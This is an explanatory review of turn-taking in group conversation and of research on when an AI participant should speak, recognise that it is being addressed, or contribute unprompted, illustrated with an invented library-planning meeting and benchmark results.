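# How an AI Should Take Part in Conversations Among Several People

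## How do people decide who speaks next in a group?

Developers built most conversational AI systems, including chatbots and voice assistants, for one user at a time. The user speaks or types and the system replies, so whose turn it is rarely comes into question. Companies and researchers now also use these systems in meetings, group chats and public deliberations, where the AI either takes part in a discussion among several people or runs it. In these settings, the AI has to decide when to speak and whom to address.

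People decide who speaks next all day long, mostly without noticing. Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that dates from the 1960s, studies how they do it. Researchers in the field record ordinary talk, transcribe it with timings down to tenths of a second, and look for the practices speakers rely on. The invented exchange below shows most of the practices that matter here. Four colleagues are planning the reopening of a public library after building work. Nobody is chairing, and a cleaner is emptying the bins at the far end of the room.

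| Line | Speaker | Words | Timing and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | The builders want two more weeks. Joel, can we still open in March? | |
| 2 | Joel | Probably, if the shelving comes. | After 0.8 seconds of silence |
| 3 | Ruth | Which shelving? | At once |
| 4 | Joel | For the children's room. It's on a lorry somewhere. | Marek says "mm hm" after "room" |
| 5 | Ines | We could open with– we could open without the children's room. | Starts together with Marek |
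| 6 | Marek | Well, the lorry– | Starts together with Ines, then stops |
| 7 | Ines | It's only one room, isn't it, Ruth? | After 1.5 seconds of silence |
| 8 | Ruth | It's the room people come for. | At once |
| 9 | Ines | Then we ask the parents first. | To Ruth |
| 10 | Marek | Did you get a tracking number? | To Joel, quietly, during line 9 |
| 11 | Joel | It's in my email. | To Marek |

### The turn-taking rules

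*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) is the standard account of how people take turns speaking. Working from tapes of natural conversation, Sacks and his colleagues set out to explain several facts: one person usually talks at a time, speakers change, overlaps are common but short, and nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand.

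Speakers, on this account, build turns out of units: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes one word. What makes a unit usable is that its beginning lets listeners foresee roughly what it will take to finish it. A person who gets a turn gets the right to one such unit. The point where the unit could be complete is a *transition-relevance place*, where another person may properly start. Ruth's opening turn has one after "weeks" and another after "March". At each of these places the same options apply, in this order:

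1. If the current speaker has selected someone, that person has the right and the duty to speak next, and nobody else has either.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may self-select, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on, and the options come round again at the next possible end.

Each option also limits how long people can wait to use the ones above it. To be sure of choosing the next speaker, Ruth would have had to do it before "weeks", because anyone could have come in there. A listener who wants the turn has to start right at the possible end, before the speaker carries on.

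To select the next speaker, a person usually has to say something that calls for a particular kind of reply, such as a question, an invitation or a complaint, and show whom it is for, such as with a name or a look. Addressing someone is not enough. Joel's answer in line 2 is plainly directed at Ruth, but it does not oblige her to speak, and any of the others could have spoken next. "Which shelving?" selects Joel without naming him, because a question about what someone has just said goes to the person who said it.

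The rules also determine what a silence means. The 0.8 seconds after line 1 belong to Joel, and his colleagues wait, probably already expecting bad news. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), a review of the field, cites corpus work that links gaps of 700 milliseconds or more with unwelcome replies. An AI that needs a second to compute its answer may therefore sound reluctant when it is merely slow. The 1.5 seconds after line 5 belong to nobody, because Ines has selected no one and any of the others could start. When none does, she continues, which turns the gap between speakers into a pause inside her own turn. Her "isn't it, Ruth?" is a standard way to end a turn that nobody has picked up, since it obliges Ruth to speak next.

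### When two people start at once

Usually only one person starts, but because the first starter gets the turn, anyone who wants it has reason to begin as early as possible. To do that, they have to foresee the end of the current unit and have something ready. Words like "well", "but" and "so" help because they claim the turn before the speaker has planned a sentence, as Marek's "Well" does, and it does little harm if someone talks over them. The incentive to start early also led to the collision at lines 5 and 6, where two listeners foresaw the same ending. Sacks and colleagues note that someone who starts second can still get the turn if their first words show a problem of understanding. If Joel had interrupted Ines with "Open what?", she would probably have stopped.

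*Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (Schegloff, 2000) examines what happens while people are talking at the same time. Schegloff first sets aside the overlaps that nobody treats as a problem: a next speaker starting on the last syllable of a turn, an "mm hm" that tells the speaker to carry on, help with a word someone is searching for, and things people do together, like laughing or congratulating. The remaining overlaps are competitive, and speakers handle them by getting louder or higher in pitch, changing pace, cutting a word off, stretching a sound or repeating what they just said. The placing of these changes suggests that they aren't stumbles, though many sound like it. In one of his recordings, a woman says she "would go into the city", stretches the first sound of "city" until her friend's overlapping sentence ends, and then repeats the whole phrase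 with nobody talking over her. Ines's restart in line 5 serves a similar purpose.

When two people talk at once, one of them usually stops quickly. Schegloff observes that it makes no difference to the organisation of the talk which one stops, although the two people may care a great deal. He also finds that when more than one person is talking, it is nearly always only two, however large the group.

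Measurements of two-person conversations support the claim that overlaps are common but brief. Levinson and Torreira measured 348 American telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. Only one person spoke for 77 percent of the time, neither for 19.2 percent and both for 3.8 percent. About 30 percent of speaker changes involved some overlap, with a median length of 205 milliseconds. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73 percent included an "mm hm", a "yeah" or another brief sign of listening or agreement. Because all the calls were between two people, they are weak evidence of how often people in a group of four talk at the same time.

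### What a third and a fourth person change

Two people in conversation speak in the order A, B, A, B. Schegloff points out in *Parties and Talking Together* (1995) that three or more speakers follow no fixed sequence, so nobody is next by default. In a pair, a listener can stay silent when the speaker might be finished, because the next turn will still come to them. In a group, a listener who waits may find that someone else has started and has then selected a fourth person. This pushes everyone towards quick starts and short turns.

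The next speaker also tends to be the person who spoke just before the current one. Ruth asks a question, Joel answers, Ruth queries the answer and Joel explains, while Ines and Marek say nothing. Much of this comes from questions about hearing or understanding, which return the turn to the previous speaker. The tendency can't be seen in a pair, where the two people alternate anyway, but it can leave out one person in a group of three and two in a group of four. The psychologist Robert Bales had treated speaking time in small groups as nearly a direct measure of the power a member tries to exercise. Because of this tendency, Sacks and colleagues cautioned that some of the inequality in speaking time may come from the turn-taking system itself.

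Breaking into such an exchange is hard. Schegloff describes a conversation in a New York furniture store about a broken window. Vic and James are going back and forth, and Mike wants to tell James that the culprit could at least have let him know. Mike needs seven tries. He abandons four partway, finishes two with no effect because someone is talking over him, and gets an acknowledgement for the seventh, when almost no one is talking over him. When two people compete for one listener, the listener often settles it by looking at one of them, and the other drops out.

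With a fourth person, the conversation can also split in two. By line 10, Marek and Joel are having their own conversation about the lorry, while Ruth and Ines keep talking about the parents. A group that wants to stay together has to pass turns around, since any two people who go without a turn for a while can start talking to each other. This doesn't always work, because a speaker can also hand out turns in a way that encourages a split.

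In Schegloff's analysis, turns are distributed among parties rather than individuals, and a party may be several people who are in the same position for the moment. In his example, one couple arrives for dinner with news about a friend in hospital. The hosts respond at the same instant, one to say she already knows and the other to ask what the news is, and then the two guests talk over each other in surprise. Each overlap comes from two people on the same side of the announcement, who are not competing for the turn. If Ruth and Joel had both met the builders, either of them could have answered a question about the delay, and the rules would not determine which.

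### Participants, bystanders and the floor

The terms "speaker" and "listener" are too coarse to describe a room with five people. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished several kinds of listener. The *addressee* is the person the speaker is talking to, as Joel is in line 1. Ines and Marek are *ratified participants* at that moment. Ruth isn't addressing them, but they belong to the conversation, she expects them to follow it, and they may speak when there is an opening. The cleaner is a *bystander*, who can hear every word but has no standing to reply. These roles shift from line to line. When the conversation splits, Ines becomes almost a bystander to the talk about shelving that she was part of ten seconds earlier.

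An AI on a laptop in the middle of the table hears as much as anyone, but that doesn't determine whether the four people regard it as a participant or as more of a bystander, like a cleaner working in the room.

Carole Edelsky, a linguist who studied recordings of a university committee, added a distinction between having a turn and having the *floor*. A turn is a stretch of talk that someone means as a contribution. The floor is the recognised right to be the one speaking, or to hold the group's attention. The two often coincide, but not always, so counting turns would miss much of how people hold the floor. Marek isn't trying to take the floor when he says "mm hm", but he tries and fails when he says "Well, the lorry–". Ines arguably keeps the floor during her 1.5 seconds of silence, because the others are still considering her proposal. Edelsky also found stretches in which several committee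 members held the floor jointly, talking over one another and finishing one another's points, and nobody treated this as interruption.

### How fast people respond

Anthropologists had long reported that some peoples leave long silences between speakers and others leave none. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, tested this on ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. They filmed natural conversations and measured the time from the end of each yes/no question to the start of the response. The mean over all ten languages was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, with Japanese fastest at 7 and Danish slowest at 469. In all ten languages, confirmations came sooner than denials, responses with a nod or other visible sign came sooner than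 speech alone, and people responded faster when the questioner was looking at them.

The team counted a nod or an audible breath before speaking as the start of a response, so its response times are earlier than they would be if measured to the first word. The study also used yes/no questions, which are an easy case because they usually select the next speaker. There is fairly good evidence that the timing of answers is representative of turns in general. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* describes a Dutch comparison that found no significant difference between answers and a random sample of speaker changes. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* found a broadly similar distribution across all speaker changes in a large set of telephone calls. Neither comparison separates out the cases where the last speaker has selected nobody, which matter most in a group.

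The average gap between turns also varies by language. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the mean gap between question and answer was 0.75 seconds over 62 cases, and about half of all silences in those conversations lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages in which the average gap was only 59 milliseconds. If an AI always waited the same length of time before speaking, the wait would be rudely short in some places and too long in others.

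Gaps this short are surprising, because preparing even a single word takes a person 600 milliseconds or more. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* gives the usual explanation that people begin planning their reply partway through the other person's turn, which requires them to predict when it will end. They seem to rely mainly on the words. The psychologist JP de Ruiter told Tufts Now, in *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job...* (2024), that people who hear the words in a monotone can still find most of the right places to come in, but people who hear only the melody of speech cannot. Melody still helps, though. Levinson and Torreira describe Dutch experiments in which listeners used the final rise of a question to tell that it was ending.

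The speech researchers Heldner and Edlund object that under 1 percent of speaker changes happen with less than 10 milliseconds between speakers, and that over 40 percent come late enough for the next speaker simply to have reacted to silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that people do not perceive a gap or overlap shorter than about 120 milliseconds, so "no gap" was never meant that literally. They add that noticing a silence takes about 200 milliseconds and choosing even between two prepared responses takes another 350, for a total of about 550, while 70 to 82 percent of changes happen within 500. This rough arithmetic suggests that people usually do not wait for silence.

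### Chaired meetings and text chat

The 1974 rules describe casual conversation, but many of the groups that might invite an AI talk in other ways. Sacks and colleagues placed conversation at one end of a range and put debates and ceremonies, where everyone knows the order beforehand, at the other. Meetings with a chair fall in between. The chair may speak first and again after each other speaker, and can use any of those turns to choose who speaks next. If Ruth had been chairing, Ines and Marek would have tried to catch her eye, and the collision at lines 5 and 6 would probably not have happened. Turns get longer as more of the order is fixed in advance. Conversation keeps as many people as possible eligible for the next turn but has no way to share turns out evenly, whereas a fixed order can make the sharing fairer. A fixed order can also serve other ends, such as observing rank. In Burundi,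 an ethnographer found people speaking strictly by rank, with the second speaker first declaring agreement with the senior one and then, quite often, arguing the opposite.

The authors admitted that they had barely looked into such comparisons. The rules only loosely fit an ordinary workplace meeting, where a chair directs the discussion some of the time.

Text chat removes more of the cues people use to take turns. If the library meeting took place in a group chat, Ines and Marek could not talk over each other. Both messages would arrive whole, and neither writer would have to give way. Readers see nothing until the writer presses send, and then cannot tell whether a second message is coming, so the transition-relevance place has no close counterpart. In speech, listeners assume a turn is about the one just before it unless the speaker marks it otherwise. In a busy chat, Joel's answer may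 appear under three unrelated messages, which is why people tag names, quote and open threads. Joel's 0.8-second pause was revealing in speech, but the same delay in chat would not be, because he might be on a train.

A long spoken turn keeps everyone else from talking. In a group chat, people can still post after a long message, and they can skim it, but it takes time to read and pushes other people's messages off the screen. An AI that posts three paragraphs after every remark can make the chat useless for the people in it without ever interrupting anyone.

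### From what people do to what an AI should do

This account of turn-taking is not a specification for engineers. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025), a study of how people talk around voice assistants and robots, explains one reason why. Speakers produce the order of a conversation together, and describing that order doesn't explain what has to happen inside any one of them to produce it.

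Even if engineers solved that, the rules would still be a poor guide to conduct, because they give the turn to whoever starts first. This works tolerably well among people partly because they all plan speech at a similarly slow pace. A machine that could begin within a few milliseconds of every point where a speaker might be finished would take every open turn without breaking a rule. The rules also give everyone in the conversation an equal claim to speak, but a group may want to decide for itself whether an AI newcomer should have that claim. And people sometimes speak by rank or leave two colleagues out for minutes at a time, habits that few would want a machine to copy merely because they are common.

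Designers can use these findings to predict how people are likely to take what an AI does. People hear a late answer as a reluctant one, and they treat interruption as an offence. A system that ignores these expectations will annoy or mislead people, whatever its builders intended. The 1974 rules would allow an AI to speak in the 1.5 seconds after Ines's proposal, but whether it should depends on whether it knows something the four of them need, and on what Marek, who has just given way, would have said if it had stayed quiet.

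## Can it tell when it is being spoken to?

Before an AI at the library meeting can decide whether to speak in the silence after Ines's proposal, it has to know whether a particular person is expected to answer. The pause after "Joel, can we still open in March?" was Joel's to fill and anyone could fill the one after Ines's proposal, but the two sound the same through a microphone.

Most voice assistants decide when to reply from sound alone. Software classifies each moment as speech or silence, and the assistant replies once the silence has lasted a set time. Rudaz and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's voice mode worked this way too, because OpenAI's developer documentation from 2025 lists the length of that silence as an adjustable setting. With one user, this method mostly works because a person who stops talking has probably finished and nobody else is there to reply. In a group, most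 pauses fall between people who are talking to each other. Text chatbots have a similar problem because they reply to every message. Such a bot would answer Ruth's question to Joel before Joel could. Requiring a wake word prevents this, but the assistant then misses requests that don't include its name.

### Three judgements

Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, split the problem into three predictions:

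- **Addressee:** whether the speaker is talking to one person, to the group or to nobody in particular.
- **Turn change:** whether the same person will carry on or someone else will take over.
- **Next speaker:** who that someone else will be.

In a pair, the first and third questions have only one possible answer. In a group, their answers can differ, since Joel can direct a reply to Ruth without obliging her to speak. A remark can also be addressed to some people more than others. Ines's "isn't it, Ruth?" is for Ruth, but Ines presumably wants Joel and Marek to hear it as well. Most research nevertheless assigns each utterance a single addressee, according to *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026), which proposes continuous levels of address instead.

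### Speak or stay silent

An assistant controls only its own part in the conversation, so it can reduce all this to deciding at each pause whether to speak. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests that decision using transcripts of conversations among people. After each utterance, a language model plays each participant who wasn't speaking, reads the conversation so far and chooses to speak or stay silent. The test has 120,160 of these decision points: 11,900 from recorded design meetings, 8,970 from the television series *Friends* and 99,290 from companies' earnings calls.

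The researchers sorted the cases into four categories. The right answer is to speak when someone has addressed the person directly, or when the person is active in the exchange and the context calls for a response. The right answer is to stay silent when the person is a bystander, or when the others have mentioned the person without expecting a reply.

The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of "speak" cases the model gets right and the share of "silent" cases it gets right. Suppose a conversation has 100 pauses and the model should speak at 20 of them. If it never speaks, it is right 80 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50 percent, the same as flipping a coin. If it speaks at 15 of the 20 and stays silent at 48 of the other 80, its plain accuracy falls to 63 percent, but its balanced accuracy rises to (75 + 60) / 2 = 67.5 percent.

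None of the eight models did well without special training. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 64 percent on the earnings calls, and it managed about 61 percent on the meetings and on *Friends*. Most of the smaller models scored close to 50, usually because they spoke far too often. The results for *Friends* show the pattern, with each figure giving the percentage of cases right:

| Category | Right answer | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
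|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly addressed | Speak | 83 | 83 | 97 | 100 |
| Context calls for a response | Speak | 79 | 81 | 85 | 63 |
| Bystander | Silent | 78 | 87 | 50 | 87 |
| Mentioned, not addressed | Silent | 28 | 34 | 16 | 69 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to the bias. In the design meetings, it was right in 89 percent of the cases where the person was a bystander, but it stayed silent in nearly half the cases where someone had addressed the person directly.

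Bhagtani and colleagues then trained the six open models on labelled examples from the same sources. They report gains in balanced accuracy of up to 23 points, though one model's score on the earnings calls rose by almost 27. Most of the improvement came from learning to keep quiet, but as the table shows, the trained Llama model also missed many more of the openings where the context called for a response. A model trained on all three sources together reached about 72 percent on average, yet on *Friends* it responded to only 43 percent of direct addresses. Few groups would tolerate an assistant that ignored more than half the questions put to it, and this failure can't be seen in the average. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends counting wrongful speech and wrongful silence separately.

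### Who spoke next and who should have

Three people took the same test on 360 cases from *Friends*. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 60 to 66 percent, and they agreed with one another only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that the task is hard even for people and that the best of their trained models match or exceed human performance.

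The fourth row of the table suggests a different reading. The three annotators got 28 percent of the "mentioned, not addressed" cases right. If they had merely been unsure, they would have scored closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They consistently thought the person should speak, which was wrong according to the answer key.

In the answer key, which comes from the transcript, the right answer is "speak" if the person produced the next utterance and "silent" otherwise. At the library meeting, Ines and Marek both start talking after Joel's remark about the lorry, and they have an equal claim to the turn. The key would mark one of them right to speak and the other wrong. The study's own example of someone "referenced but not addressed" has the same problem. Chandler says "Get there faster Joey!", Joey gasps as he finally understands, and Chandler goes on talking. Chandler was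 plainly addressing Joey, but Joey replied with a gasp, which doesn't count as a turn.

*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the correct answers when the scenes are created. A language model wrote 2,000 scenes in which three or four people talk in the presence of an assistant called Aria, with a label on every turn for what Aria should do. Human reviewers checked a sample of 992 turns meant to require silence and agreed with 99.7 percent of the labels. Given the transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed silent on 92 to 99 percent of the turns that only mentioned Aria. It had scored 34 percent on the supposedly equivalent cases in *Friends*. Generated scenes are tidier than sitcom dialogue, which probably explains some of the gap, but much of it must come from the labels.

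These scenes also show a weakness that is harder to see in the other test. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to 95 percent of requests that named Aria, but to only 30 percent of matching requests that left the name out and relied on context. The reviewers checked 50 of the unnamed requests and recognised all of them as meant for Aria. So a capable model reading a clean transcript can tell whether it is being talked to or talked about, but it misses most requests that don't use its name.

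Predicting who spoke next is still useful, and it supplies training data with little effort. But a model trained this way learns to do what the people in the recordings did, whether or not they should have done it. *Speak for Me* (2026), which describes an AI that stands in for an absent person at meetings, first uses the context alone to score whether speaking was appropriate, and only then compares what the AI said with what the person really said.

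### Adding voices and faces

The task is easier with a transcript that names the speakers than in a room, where a system has to work out who is talking. But in a room it can also use tone of voice and gaze. Fukuda and colleagues tested how much these help, using ten recorded four-person meetings. Twelve people also watched 29 minutes of the recordings, pausing after each utterance to say who was being addressed and who would speak next. The scores below are for those 347 utterances. The first two columns give the percentage right. The third is an F1 score, which rewards including the right person among the guesses and penalises wrong guesses.

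| | Addressee | Turn change | Next speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple guessing | 28 | 65 | 25 |
| People | 67 | 75 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with transcript, sound and video | 61 | 70 | 58 |
| The same, plus hand-made gaze labels | 64 | 71 | 63 |
| Transcript only | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Sound, video and current utterance, no earlier talk | 38 | 67 | 26 |

Adding sound and video to the transcript barely helped the model. The earlier conversation helped far more, and without it the model could barely guess the next speaker. Labels showing where the speaker was looking seemed to help a little even though the model already had the video, so it was probably not working out gaze from the video itself. For a text-only model, Qwen3-14B, the same labels raised the next-speaker score from 51 to 68 across all ten meetings.

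People were better than the models at recognising who was being addressed and at predicting a change of turn, but a text-only model beat them at naming the next speaker. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who were not native speakers of English, watched from a fixed camera, and had to remember the earlier talk while the models could reread it. Someone sitting at the table would probably do better.

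Newer systems have improved little. In *BEARING* (November 2026), the best models correctly identified who was being addressed in 55 to 56 percent of utterances, compared with 47 percent for always answering "the group".

Gaze can also mislead. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, wrote sentences that could equally be meant for an AI or for another person in a virtual room, and told the models which way the speaker was facing. One model's accuracy rose from 56 to 99.5 percent when the speaker faced the intended listener, and fell from 55 to 9 percent when the speaker faced the other one. A sensible person would also follow the speaker's gaze when the wording is that ambiguous. But people in meetings often look at a slide, their notes or the colleague they are talking about, and a system that relies so heavily on direction will then pick the wrong listener.

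In live speech, the main obstacle is an earlier step, working out who said what. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in a word game with three simulated people, where the rules and the last speaker's identity determined whether it was the agent's turn. All the agents scored between 46 and 53 percent, where guessing gives 50, although most replied almost every time someone addressed them by name. Telling the agents that several people might be present did not help. A text model scored 49 percent when given the words without speaker labels and 98 percent with them. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime scored at chance in the group but 76 percent when it played against one person.

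Speech models can be selective about when they respond, but some hardly ever stay silent. In Ma and colleagues' scenes, PersonaPlex stayed silent in only 4 percent of the moments that required it. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed silent in 93 percent and still responded to about 95 percent of requests, though fewer than half of its answers were correct.

### What people do around an agent that answers everything

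When an assistant can't tell who is being addressed, the people around it have to manage the problem. Rudaz and colleagues filmed people in France with a museum robot and with ChatGPT's voice mode. They use the term *omnirelevance of speech* for situations where anything a person says aloud may start the agent talking.

In one recording, a beginner called Cédric is learning a card game from ChatGPT while Guillaume and Adrien, who know the game better, sit at the table and listen. Cédric asks ChatGPT how many cards each player gets. Guillaume, who knows the answer, holds up three fingers and mouths "trois". ChatGPT recommends ten. Adrien questions this under his breath, and Guillaume mouths "trois" again and shakes his head. When Cédric tells ChatGPT that they would rather play with three, it replies that three is perfect to start with. The friends keep up their own conversation alongside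 the one with ChatGPT, but only by whispering and gesturing.

Emma, who has lost her central vision, asks ChatGPT to read her a newspaper. She says "yes", "alright" and "okay" as it reads, as anyone might to a person reading aloud, and ChatGPT repeatedly breaks off mid-word. After the fifth interruption she clicks her tongue and twists her mouth, as if she had made the mistake herself. She gives no more of these responses for the rest of the recording.

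These are close readings of a few recordings, and Adrien is one of the researchers, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Emma was also alone with the assistant. But people in a group use such small sounds too, as Marek did with his "mm hm", and would have the same reason to stop. When people hide talk from an assistant, it also can't use that talk to work out whether the next question is meant for it.

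### Answering, keeping quiet and asking

At a minimum, an AI should answer when someone addresses it, because the others will wait for its reply. This includes requests that don't use its name, which current models often miss. The AI no longer needs to answer if someone else does so first. Ma and colleagues tested this by having a person resolve the question while the assistant was still talking, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 stopped in 56 percent of these cases.

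When people are only talking about the AI, it should stay silent. If Ruth tells Joel that the assistant has already drafted the letter to parents, Joel should reply, not the assistant. Models already do this well when they read a labelled transcript, so builders of text assistants have little excuse for getting it wrong.

When the AI can't tell whether it is being spoken to, it should ask briefly, for example "Was that for me?" This recommendation rests more on argument than on experiment, because Bhagtani and colleagues gave their models only two choices, to speak or to stay silent, and Ma and colleagues count any new question from the assistant as an intrusion when it should be quiet. The AI should also ask rarely, since a system that misjudges the addressee of about four utterances in ten would become a nuisance if it checked every time it was in doubt. It should wait a moment and ask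 only if nobody else responds and the speaker seems to expect an answer. When Ruth asks "Which shelving?", Joel answers at once, so the AI doesn't need to ask.

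## When should it speak without being asked?

An AI could tell the library meeting many useful things that nobody will think to ask for. Suppose the group has given it the supplier's emails, and one of them contains the delivery date for the missing shelving. Ines has just proposed opening without the children's room, nobody has addressed the AI, and anyone could speak during the 1.5 seconds of silence. The date is plainly relevant to what the four are deciding. An AI that is allowed to contribute at such a moment is a *proactive agent*, and it has to judge whether to speak now or wait for a better opening.

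### Weighing the interruption

The standard rule, from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), is that a program should act unasked only when the expected value of acting is greater than that of doing nothing. Horvitz described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and could open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. Because the program couldn't determine whether the user wanted this, it estimated the probability.

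Some invented numbers show how this works for the library. If the four want the delivery date, hearing it is worth 10 to them. Interrupting does 6 units of harm, or 1.5 for each listener. Speaking yields 10 − 6 = 4 if they want the date and −6 if they don't. With *p* as the probability that they want it, speaking is worth 10*p* − 6 on average and silence is worth 0, so the AI should speak only if *p* is above 0.6. Horvitz calls this point the threshold probability. It rises when an unwanted interruption would do more harm, for example because the user is concentrating hard, and it falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by missing the help.

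LookOut served one user, but in a group an interruption disturbs everyone, including people who have no use for the fact. *Jarvis* (2026) points out that a spoken remark also takes a turn that someone else might have used. In *Decisions about Turns in Multiparty Conversation*, Bohus and Horvitz (2011) extended the cost-benefit approach to spoken conversations among several people. They also accounted for the system's delays, because an opening may have closed by the time the program is ready to use it.

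The rule as stated compares speaking now with never speaking. It leaves out waiting, the option a considerate colleague uses most. If the AI is certain that the group wants the date, speaking now yields 4. But Joel has the same email, and there may be an even chance that he will soon mention the date himself. If he does, the group gets the full 10 with no interruption. If he doesn't, the AI can still speak a little later for 3, because by then the date is worth only 9. Waiting yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, so the AI should wait even though speaking now would do some good. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the chance that somebody else supplies the date is more than one in seven.

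How long to wait is a question that Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out for computer alerts. Their policy holds a message until the person is free or a deadline passes, whichever comes first. They logged when 113 of their colleagues were busy and found that a busy spell lasted 43 seconds on average, so even a short delay would avoid many interruptions. In the simplest version of their mathematics, it pays to go on waiting while

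*rate at which the message loses value* < *λ* × *c*,

where *λ* is the chance per unit of time that the person becomes free and *c* is the cost of interrupting. In a group, the nearest thing to a free moment is a natural opening for the message. If each turn has a 10 percent chance of bringing one and an interruption costs 6, waiting one more turn is worthwhile as long as the date loses less than 0.6 of its value in the meantime. If Ruth is about to email the parents, the date will lose nearly all its value at once, and the AI should speak before she does.

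Nobody has actual figures for any of this, least of all during a meeting. Designers of proactive agents have mostly let a language model weigh whether to speak.

### A score for every thought

In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) first asked people how they decide when to speak. Twenty-four people chatted on Slack in groups of three, then reviewed each conversation and explained why they had spoken or kept quiet. Relevance came up 77 times, more than twice as often as any other reason. The other reasons were filling a gap in what the group knew, balancing who talked, coherence, the pace of the conversation, the remark's likely impact, originality and urgency. People also said they held back when they expected someone else to cover the point or when another person seemed about to speak.

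The researchers turned these reasons into a procedure, which the AI repeats throughout the conversation:

1. **Trigger.** A new message arrives, or nobody writes for ten seconds.
2. **Retrieval.** The system looks through its stored knowledge and its earlier unspoken thoughts for items that resemble the latest message. Items it hasn't used for a while count for less.
3. **Candidate thoughts.** A language model writes several short thoughts. Some are quick reactions to the last message and others draw on the retrieved material.
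4. **Motivation score.** The model picks the two strongest reasons for saying each thought now and the two strongest against, then rates the thought from 1 to 5. The system averages the possible ratings by the probability the model gives each one, and raises the result by 2 percent for every step since the AI last spoke.
5. **Threshold.** If the turn is open to anyone, the AI says its best thought when the score reaches a set level. Interrupting someone who is due to speak takes a higher score. If the AI itself is due to speak, it uses its best thought whatever the score.

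Suppose the model gives the delivery date a 20 percent chance of deserving a 3, a 70 percent chance of a 4 and a 10 percent chance of a 5. The score is the weighted average, 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.9. Liu and colleagues tested an "active contributor" with a threshold of 3.59, which would speak at once, and a "selective participant" with a threshold of 4.09, which would stay quiet. But each further step of silence raises the score by 2 percent. After three steps it reaches 3.9 × 1.02³, or about 4.14, and the selective version speaks too, though nothing about the date has changed. The adjustment assumes that people feel a stronger urge to join in the longer they have been silent, but it is hard to see why a group would want an assistant to imitate that.

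The procedure also has no step that compares speaking now with speaking later. The AI keeps thoughts that scored too low to say and can return to them, but a high score in an open turn always leads to speech. In the library example, it would announce the date without estimating the chance that Joel was about to.

The best-known result, that people preferred Inner Thoughts 82 percent of the time, comes from chats in which all four participants were AI agents, so it is only indirect evidence about groups of people. The competing system chose speakers by predicting who would talk next, and when a turn was open to anyone, the models Liu and colleagues tested were about as accurate as guessing. In the more relevant test, the agent joined Slack chats with six pairs of people. Six of the 12 people preferred the version that contributed actively, four preferred one that talked almost constantly,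 and two preferred one that spoke selectively. Seven liked the selective version least because it seemed uninterested. These were ten-minute chats about hobbies, travel and weekends, where the agent's main role was to keep people company. The selective version might have done better in a meeting where people had to make a decision.

### Deciding before or after writing

Inner Thoughts works out what it would say and then decides whether to say it. The agent in *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) first decides whether to speak and then works out what to say. One prompt, the *scheduler*, makes a language model answer only "send" or "wait". If the answer is "send", another prompt, the *generator*, produces the message. In a conversation with *n* participants, the scheduler prompt encourages the agent to join in if it has sent less than 1/*n* of the messages, and tells it to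 let others have their turn if it has sent more.

Eckhaus and colleagues tested the agent in Mafia, a party game in which players try to work out who secretly belongs to the mafia and vote suspects out. Sixty-four people played 21 games by text chat, knowing that one player was an AI but not which. The agent sent 4.28 messages per daytime round, compared with 4.54 for a person, and the gaps between its messages were similar to theirs. Afterwards, 59.6 percent of the answers about which player was the AI were right. Guessing among about seven other players would have been right about 15 percent of the time, so people did much better than chance, although the researchers take the result as a sign that they struggled to spot the AI. Its timing probably didn't give it away. Players rated its timing higher than its relevance or how human it seemed, and its messages were more than twice as long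 as theirs.

Blending in is an odd aim for an assistant, though it makes sense in Mafia, where the most talkative players tended to get voted out. A 1/*n* target would have the AI at the library meeting make a fifth of the remarks even if it had less than that to contribute. And a scheduler that runs before a message is written can't take into account how useful the message would be.

Eckhaus and colleagues suggested, as a next step, having the agent write a message first and then decide whether to send it. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond What to Say*, adapting Inner Thoughts to Werewolf, a version of the same game. Their agent also scores whether a thought would help its team and whether it might give away a secret. They compared it with a simpler agent that speaks when addressed, stays quiet when someone else is due to speak, and otherwise speaks at random 30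 percent of the time.

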